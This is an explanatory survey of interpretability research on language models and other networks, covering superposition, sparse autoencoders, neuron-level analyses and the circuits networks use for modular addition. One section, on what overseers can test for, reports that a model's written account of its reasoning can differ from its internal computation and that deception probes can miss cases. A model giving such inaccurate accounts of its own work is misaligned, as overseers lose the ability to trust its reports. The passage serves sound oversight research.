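# Alien Representations in Neural Networks: Reading, Translating and Controlling Them

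## What an internal representation is and what would make one alien

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. An automatic procedure called training finds their values. A trained network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output, and some patterns in those numbers stand for things such as a language, a chess threat or a spider. These patterns are the network's internal representations. Nobody designed them, and they need not follow the categories people think in. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what these representations are.

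Most current work concerns large language models, networks that produce text, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, engineers start with random parameters, sometimes trillions of them, and have the network repeatedly guess the next word of a text. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Developers then usually add two more kinds of training. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, selected set of texts, such as good answers to common questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a scoring procedure grades it, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards answers that score well. Many models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the final answer. All of this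 training grades outputs. In its usual form, it sets no requirements for the numbers the network computes in between, so developers have to search for the network's representations themselves.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8".

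The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each token position then has its own running list, called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the layers as a series of additions to this stream. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately. If h is the list at one position, the layer turns it into h + a + f, where a is the attention block's output and f is the feed-forward block's output. A position can draw only on positions before it, so only the last position, at the word "is", has access to the whole sentence. After the final layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix converts the stream at that position into a score for every token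 in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and "8" gets the highest probability.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position. The open model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. If each of the eleven words in the spider prompt were one token, that model would produce 352 activations, or about 1.4 million numbers. A researcher can print all of these numbers without learning what they represent.

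The model's activations should contain something about spiders, since the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a search for it. The method gives every token in the vocabulary a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as an activation. Adding a little of that direction to an activation makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the token then or later. The researchers found the "spider" direction strongly present in the middle layers. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in each activation and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

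To test whether the spider direction simply contains some "8", the team compared swaps of the unspoken intermediate with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 per cent, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs. Over 50 two-step prompts, the swap made the matching answer the top one 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) had reported a similar case, in which the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

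### What counts as a representation

A representation is a pattern in a network's activations that reliably tracks something and that later computation uses. The spider pattern qualifies because it appears when spiders matter to the text and later layers use it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) uses much the same definition and stresses how much it excludes. There are astronomically many ways to divide a network's possible activations into two groups, and the network's computation uses almost none of them.

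Tracking a property only requires carrying information about it, and an activation may carry information that the model never uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) introduces this notion of tracking with standard examples from philosophy, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. To find out whether a model registers grammatical number, for example, they collect activations over singular and plural nouns and fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high for plurals and low for singulars. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warned that it is much less clear what else a successful probe shows. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, as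 in the swap of spider for ant.

Philosophers would also ask whether a representation must be capable of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, which include use by the system and the possibility of misrepresentation, because a system's errors should explain its failures. The 2025 paper keeps the criterion of use but drops the one about error, on the view that neither representing nor misrepresenting explains anything alone. The disagreement matters little for reading a model, since a spider pattern that sometimes appears on text about crabs is worth finding either way.

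A feature is one unit of what a network represents, and researchers often model it as a direction, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If v is a direction of length one, the product v·h measures how much of the feature an activation h contains. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs, giving h + αv, to change the model's behaviour. Ablation removes the component along v, giving h − (v·h)v, to see what depends on it. Treating features as directions is a simplification, because some representations have other shapes (models can lay out the days of the week in a circle) and a network can hold more features than an activation has numbers.

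### A strange code, a new concept, or no concept

A representation that a researcher cannot interpret may still encode an ordinary concept, stored in a form that is hard to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks lines at about the right column, so it must be keeping some track of their length. Yet in one such passage the researchers' readout showed no number words, and changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model for the length of a line, number words appeared at twenty positions, the model answered "46", and the same change shifted the answer to "65". Line length is an ordinary concept, but while the model is only wrapping text, it keeps the count in a form that this tool misses.

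A learnable concept is one that people lack but can acquire through definition, examples or practice. The usual example comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned the game by playing against itself, and picked those that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters studied positions that exemplified these concepts and got better at solving such positions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) build on that result in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* to argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts. They call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", using "alien" more loosely than we do below.

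An alien representation, in the strict sense, is one for which people have no adequate concept and could not learn one, however much they were taught. So far the only examples are imagined. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that prepares an ending and then avoids it, an exception that changes how one reads a legal rule, a late branch in a computer program, and a picture in which the apparent object turns out to be background. "Expectation violation" comes close to describing what these share, but they suggest that the model might be tracking something more exact. The example is slightly awkward because a reader who sees the list already half grasps what unites it and might grasp the rest after a few hundred more cases, which would mean that the concept was learnable and so not alien in the strict sense.

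The same problem arises in real cases. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that no strong human would have expected. In 2025, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that nobody yet understood the general concept behind it. It may be a concept people will never have, or one that nobody has taught properly. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a research essay on a University of Chicago site, compares interpretability researchers to people in the year 500 listening to a modern physicist explain electronics. But those people's descendants learned electronics with the same kind of brain, once physics had advanced enough, so a concept can be out of reach for one audience at one time without being alien in the strict sense.

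People can understand a representation that they have no word for. The LessWrong post *Could LLMs help generate new concepts in human language* describes features in GPT-2, a small early language model, that made sense to the person examining them even though no language that person spoke had a word for them. Similarly, Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference even though they call both "blue".

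### Why opacity proves little

Every activation is unreadable at first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as "lists of raw numbers", which is as true of an activation containing "spider" as it would be of one containing something no human could think. A researcher may therefore fail to read a representation because the tool is inadequate, because of how the model stores the concept, or because the researcher lacks the concept. Only the third reason bears on whether the representation is alien, and even then the researcher may be able to learn the concept.

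Past failures to interpret networks are also a reason for patience. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines individual neurons, which his field had largely written off as unreadable. In 2023 an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of the newer Qwen3-32B, with better tools, classed roughly 90 per cent of neurons as having one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent as not yet understood. These figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata, who presents the essay as a working hypothesis, says they depend on the threshold chosen. His result on InceptionV1, an older image model, is clearer. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been readable, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the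 same size and training data. The neurons had been unreadable largely because of how engineers had built the network.

None of this shows that the remaining few per cent are familiar too. A label can also fit a neuron's strongest responses and still miss what the neuron does, so a neuron that counts as readable on this measure may still be misunderstood.

### Translation and control

A translation maps activations to human terms and preserves what a representation tracks and how the model uses it. Control means changing a model's behaviour in an intended way by acting on a representation. In practice, either can be achieved without the other. Hewitt and colleagues treat them as one problem of communication, in which understanding and control are often two aspects of the same thing, and that seems right as an aim.

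*Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment on two features that respond when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Judging by the texts that activate them, both seem to mean "green", and both favour green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature leads mostly to later features involved in writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Asked for the hex value of green, the model normally gives 00FF00, but suppressing this feature changes the answer to 0000FF, which is blue. "Green" is therefore an incomplete translation, because it describes what the feature tracks well but what the model does with it poorly. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to guess which one in each group would change the model's behaviour. When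 Claude had only the usual descriptions, the correct feature's average rank was 0.446, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.5. Information about downstream connections improved the average to 0.355.

Even a complete translation of a network's representations may not let researchers control it. Networks often contain several independent groups of components that do the same job, and Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers switched off one part and others took over its function. Removing a component can therefore leave the network's behavior unchanged, even when researchers know exactly what that component represents.

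To control a representation without translating it, a researcher needs a procedure that finds the same pattern again on new inputs, a way to alter that pattern, and an effect that recurs and that random alterations of the same size do not produce. None of these requires a description in words. Pierucci and colleagues centre their programme on this idea, arguing that a set of coordinates is enough to specify which representation is being studied and that the question of what it means can wait. However, measured effects cover only the situations someone has tested, whereas a correct translation would give some idea of what to expect in others.

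### What overseers can test for

People who check AI systems for dangerous behaviour need to know in advance what they are checking for. They can build tests for deception, manipulation, power seeking or resistance to shutdown because they can describe those behaviours. They also read what the model writes, including its chain of thought, but this text may not show how the model reached its answer. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. Yet Anthropic found that when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

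Researchers who inspect a model's activations still have to specify what they are looking for. A probe for deception, for example, learns from examples that people have labelled as deceptive. If the model's choices depend on a distinction that doesn't match that label, the probe can classify every labelled example correctly and still fail to flag some of the cases that matter.

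## Familiar concepts stored in forms that are hard to read

Researchers who wanted to read networks began with neurons. A neuron, one unit of a feed-forward block, computes a single number from the residual stream, then adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, back to the stream in proportion to that number. Many neurons seemed to stand for more than one concept, which made networks harder to read than if each neuron stood for only one. The best-known such neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A 2023 paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, described a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

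Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The concepts are all ordinary, but the way the network stores them makes them hard to read. For several years most of the field explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by placing them along overlapping directions. Each number in an activation then combines contributions from many features.

### Five features in two dimensions

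Elhage and colleagues argued for superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to draw. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two numbers, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and spaced their directions 72 degrees apart around a circle.

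Let v₁ to v₅ be these directions, each of length one, and x₁ to x₅ the amounts of the five features. The activation is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + x₄v₄ + x₅v₅. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31 and the cosine of 144 degrees is −0.81, so reading feature 1 gives

v₁·h = x₁ + 0.31(x₂ + x₅) − 0.81(x₃ + x₄)

The reading picks up about 0.31 of each neighbour. A threshold can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero.

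| Features present, each at strength 1 | Reading of feature 1 | After the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Correctly detected |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | Correctly ignored |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | Correctly ignored |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.31 | False alarm |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0 | Missed |

Both errors occur when two features are present together. A better reader could not fix the false alarm, because v₂ + v₅ is exactly 0.62 times v₁, so the network's two numbers are the same whether features 2 and 5 are fully present or feature 1 is present at strength 0.62. The code works only when features rarely occur together, and is useless when they often do. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on 2.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent if each is present half the time.

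Large networks can fit far more directions that barely interfere, because two random directions in an activation of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016. With fifty other features present, the interference on any one reading would typically be about 0.11. Each of the 4,096 numbers mixes several features, so a person can read the features off only by knowing their directions.

### Circles, curves and crowded-out features

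The pentagon example assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature is a direction and an activation is a weighted sum of the features present. This is separate from superposition, since a model could have a separate direction for every feature and still have unused dimensions. Much of the evidence supports the hypothesis, including the swap of "spider" for "ant", but it has clear exceptions.

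*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) showed that several language models place the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, which is impossible if the days lie in order along a straight line. Moving forward two days means turning about 103 degrees. When the researchers changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday changed to match, so the model was using the circle to calculate. Describing the weekdays as seven separate directions would leave out which day follows which.

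*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes a more elaborate case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model keeps a count of the characters in the current line, and successive counts lie along a curve that winds through a space of about six dimensions. The curve takes up less space than a separate direction for each possible count, which would need well over a hundred dimensions. It also keeps neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42 apart, whereas a single straight line would put them almost on top of each other. To judge how much room is left, attention heads rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the end of the line is near. Storing counts this way may explain why a readout based on vocabulary words found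 no numbers when Claude was only wrapping text.

Even a feature stored along a straight line can be hard to find if it accounts for little of the variation in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss networks that learn to compute a simple feature and a complex one equally well. The simple feature accounts for much more of the variation, so a method that looks for the largest patterns will mostly find simple features, even when the complex one matters just as much to the output. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system built this way could add 2 and 3 while every intermediate number looked random to anyone without the key. They use this example to show that a system's internal representations may not reveal what it computes, and do not suggest that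 trained networks encrypt their activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from a large number of activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give a common form, which in the notation used here is

f = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has one entry for each feature in a dictionary much larger than the activation. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the copy ĥ is a weighted sum of K directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the tables W_enc and W_dec and the constants to minimise the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Instead of fixing K, older versions minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …), which adds a penalty for every feature they use. On the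 pentagon, a dictionary of five entries with K = 1 should recover the five directions. On a real model, people try to label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

By 2024 researchers had extracted features from large commercial models this way, and many of the features were easy to label and changed the model's output when altered. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, these results do not prove superposition, which remains a hypothesis in large language models, because dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

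A sparse autoencoder's copies of a model's activations also leave something out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much worse a model's predictions get when these copies replace the activations at one layer. They usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is now dated, but the point behind it still holds. The drop often looked small in papers because they used a linear scale, but the last small improvements in a model's predictions take the most computing power to achieve. The part the autoencoder leaves out may therefore include whatever a good model has learned that a mediocre one has not.

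Retraining the autoencoder also gives different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both dictionaries. An older design that uses the penalty λ was more stable than the TopK version, so some of the difference comes from the autoencoder's design. But if two dictionaries can both explain the activations well and still have most of their features different, neither is simply a list of what the model represents.

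Changing the dictionary's size causes a related problem. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that, for the same model, large dictionaries contained some features that small ones missed, but also combined features that small ones kept apart. One entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". No dictionary size produced the basic units. Specific entries can also take over from general ones, which researchers call absorption. An entry for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because the entry for "short" already accounts for that information. The label "begins with S" then looks right on most examples but fails on a few that are hard to predict.

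These failures leave open whether there was anything better to find. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by building a language model whose units they already knew. They trained it on children's stories, gave each layer 8,192 neurons and allowed only eight to be active at a time. Its neurons were fairly easy to describe. Given only a written description of a neuron, another model could tell texts that activated it from texts that did not about 87 per cent of the time. The figure was about 61 per cent for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

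They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer under favourable conditions, including the right dictionary size and the right K. It copied the output well, with a normalised error of 0.038 (0 is perfect). Yet the average cosine between each neuron's true output vector and the closest dictionary entry was 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. A transcoder, which has a similar design but predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. At least in this small model, a good copy is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right parts.

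### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The practical results were also disappointing. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, including ones with little data or many wrong labels, where a dictionary of meaningful features ought to have helped most. The autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on some tasks but had no consistent advantage.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It tested probes for detecting harmful requests, including requests phrased differently from the training examples. An ordinary probe did almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the differently phrased requests, where they had been expected to do especially well. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

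In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's approach. The team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, researchers would choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and use the simplest method that works. This is a sensible way to avoid refining tools that nobody needs, but it depends on knowing which problem to measure.

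### The case for neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to the neurons and asked whether the field had given up on them too early.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Those studies used the feed-forward block's output, which already sums the contributions of all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation before that sum. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on making verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the neurons by their effect on the choice of verb, kept the top few and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, matching sparse autoencoder features. Using the block's output takes about a hundred times as many components.

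They also repeated the experiment on the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with especially informative descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Altering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. The result is impressive because researchers had already found the same steps in a different model with a different tool. Still, the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

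A small circuit does not show that each neuron in it has one meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines that question by looking at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both a question about password cracking and one about the Gospels, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. The neuron would look polysemantic from these two questions alone, and the automatic description of what activates it does not mention John.

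In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This figure does not count a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen without any labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

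Cammarata goes furthest, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for messy neurons from the start. He helped find the circuit used to introduce the idea. In 2019, he and Chris Olah saw a car feature in InceptionV1 apparently spread across several dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing "car" this way for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

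He proposes recursive generalisation instead of superposition, meaning that a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it an arbitrary mixture. When he trained versions of his improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, also reports from the same essay that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

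His audit of Qwen3-32B counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations. Counting by poles is reasonable because a neuron's two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions, but a neuron with two unrelated jobs can then count as two clean units if the jobs have opposite signs. The share of poles counted as clean also depends on how readily a rater accepts a connection. "Diy" and "do it yourself" are clearly related, but an imaginative rater could find connections between many other pairs.

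A label can be stretched to fit a neuron's behaviour more easily than a prediction can. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and tested how well they predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's strong activations word by word. Replacing the real values with those predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

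They also found that most neurons have little effect on the model's prediction for any given token. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a replication across 23 open models, makes that figure look less striking. The original test did not touch the Qwen model's shared expert, which is always on. With that expert included, the model needs about 12 per cent of its active neurons, rather than about 8 per cent, to stay within the same 2.9 per cent limit. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5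 per cent, while the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could not read that many neurons for every token, even if each had a perfect label. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure next.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Much of this disagreement eases once we treat neurons and the residual stream separately. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the network to compute reliably.

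A simple count supports her claim about the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all, and they all write into a stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if even a tenth of those neurons write something distinct, their output vectors must overlap, as the pentagon's directions do. Cleaner, more specialised neurons would therefore mean a more crowded stream. The 2026 findings weaken superposition a good deal as an explanation of messy neurons, but they give little reason to doubt it in the residual stream, where probes and most sparse autoencoders are applied.

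Some evidence also counts against clean neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a denser feed-forward layer to reproduce the output of their sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the original neurons. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's finding that smaller networks use broader categories. The two experiments differ, since a layer trained to imitate a larger one has less freedom than a network that learns on its own. But the ordinary transformer in Korznikov's study did learn on its own, and its neurons could be described only slightly better than chance. They may have been messy because the network was small, with only five layers, but nobody has yet shown at what size neurons become clean, or why.

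Labelling every neuron would also leave the connections between them unexplained. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still hold that neurons are polysemantic, but their main point would apply even to perfect features. Components in different layers communicate through the crowded stream, where overlapping directions create connections between unrelated components. Two components may have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active on the same text. Someone who reads the network's weights like a program will find many such connections and can't tell from the weights alone that they are accidental.

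## Features and procedures that people do not use

In nearly all the cases so far, the concept was ordinary and was hard to read only because of how the network stored it. Networks also learn procedures that people would not think to use, and they respond to properties of their inputs that people do not notice. Arithmetic gives the clearest examples, because the right answers are known and researchers have almost completely reverse-engineered a few of the networks that do it.

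### Adding by rotation

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. It started to answer the unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

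The trained network places each number on a circle. It stores a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle from one number to the next, and combines two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the position of the sum on the circle. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

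On a twelve-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, start with their positions: 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.50 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give their sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.50, which puts it at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

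If the 113 numbers were on only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network therefore uses five circles, with different angles between successive numbers (about 45, 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees), and adds up the scores. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

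Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Keeping only those frequencies cut its prediction error by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making its predictions slightly worse.

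People don't add by rotation, but they already have the concept. The network represents this familiar concept in an unfamiliar code and also does its arithmetic in that code. People now understand the method well, after much manual work on one very small network.

### Other ways to the same answer

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different procedure. They named the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

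The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer. In general the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a point is on. The factor in front depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When they are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum, so one circle can't distinguish 1 and 7 from 2 and 8. Using several circles makes up for this. In the network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, one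 circle alone gave 32.8 per cent correct answers and three gave 91.4 per cent.

Which method a network uses seems to depend on what its parts can easily compute. The Clock multiplies the two inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the feed-forward block can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, networks tended to switch from the Clock to the Pizza.

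The Pizza is a concept that people have learned. Nobody seems to have described the procedure before, and a reader can now follow it from a diagram. Many other solutions remained unexplained. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

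*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions implement a single abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images.

Modular multiplication shows how easily researchers can mistake a solution they haven't explained for one that can't be explained. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on it used every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the analyses, which looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order. That order suits addition, but for multiplication it is more useful to list the numbers as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for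 example, the powers of 3 are: 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. Multiplying 2 by 6, the second and third numbers in the list, means adding their places to get the fifth, which is 5 (12 is 5 modulo 7). Multiplication modulo 7 thus becomes addition modulo 6. With the numbers in this kind of order, the network's representation uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition.

### How language models add

Networks trained only on modular sums may be a special case, so *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, as they add numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represents a number as a point on a shape called a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, the circle of period 2 separates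 odd from even, and the line and the circle of period 100 represent the overall size. The line needs one coordinate and each circle needs two, so nine coordinates describe the whole shape.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they substituted the complete activation and 6.13 when they used a standard method to compress the activation to the same number of dimensions as the helix. GPT-J's middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

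Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that turns two helices into one, though they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities. The helix also did worse than standard compression when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, so the model's representation of numbers must include something besides the helix. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the same models instead use a collection of narrow rules implemented by particular neurons. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that reads the circle of period 10 would seem to follow a rule about last digits.

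The helix also represents a familiar concept, number, in an unfamiliar code. People partly understand this code, and it isn't very strange, since ordinary decimal notation also breaks a number into cycles of 10 and 100, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out.

### Image features that people cannot see

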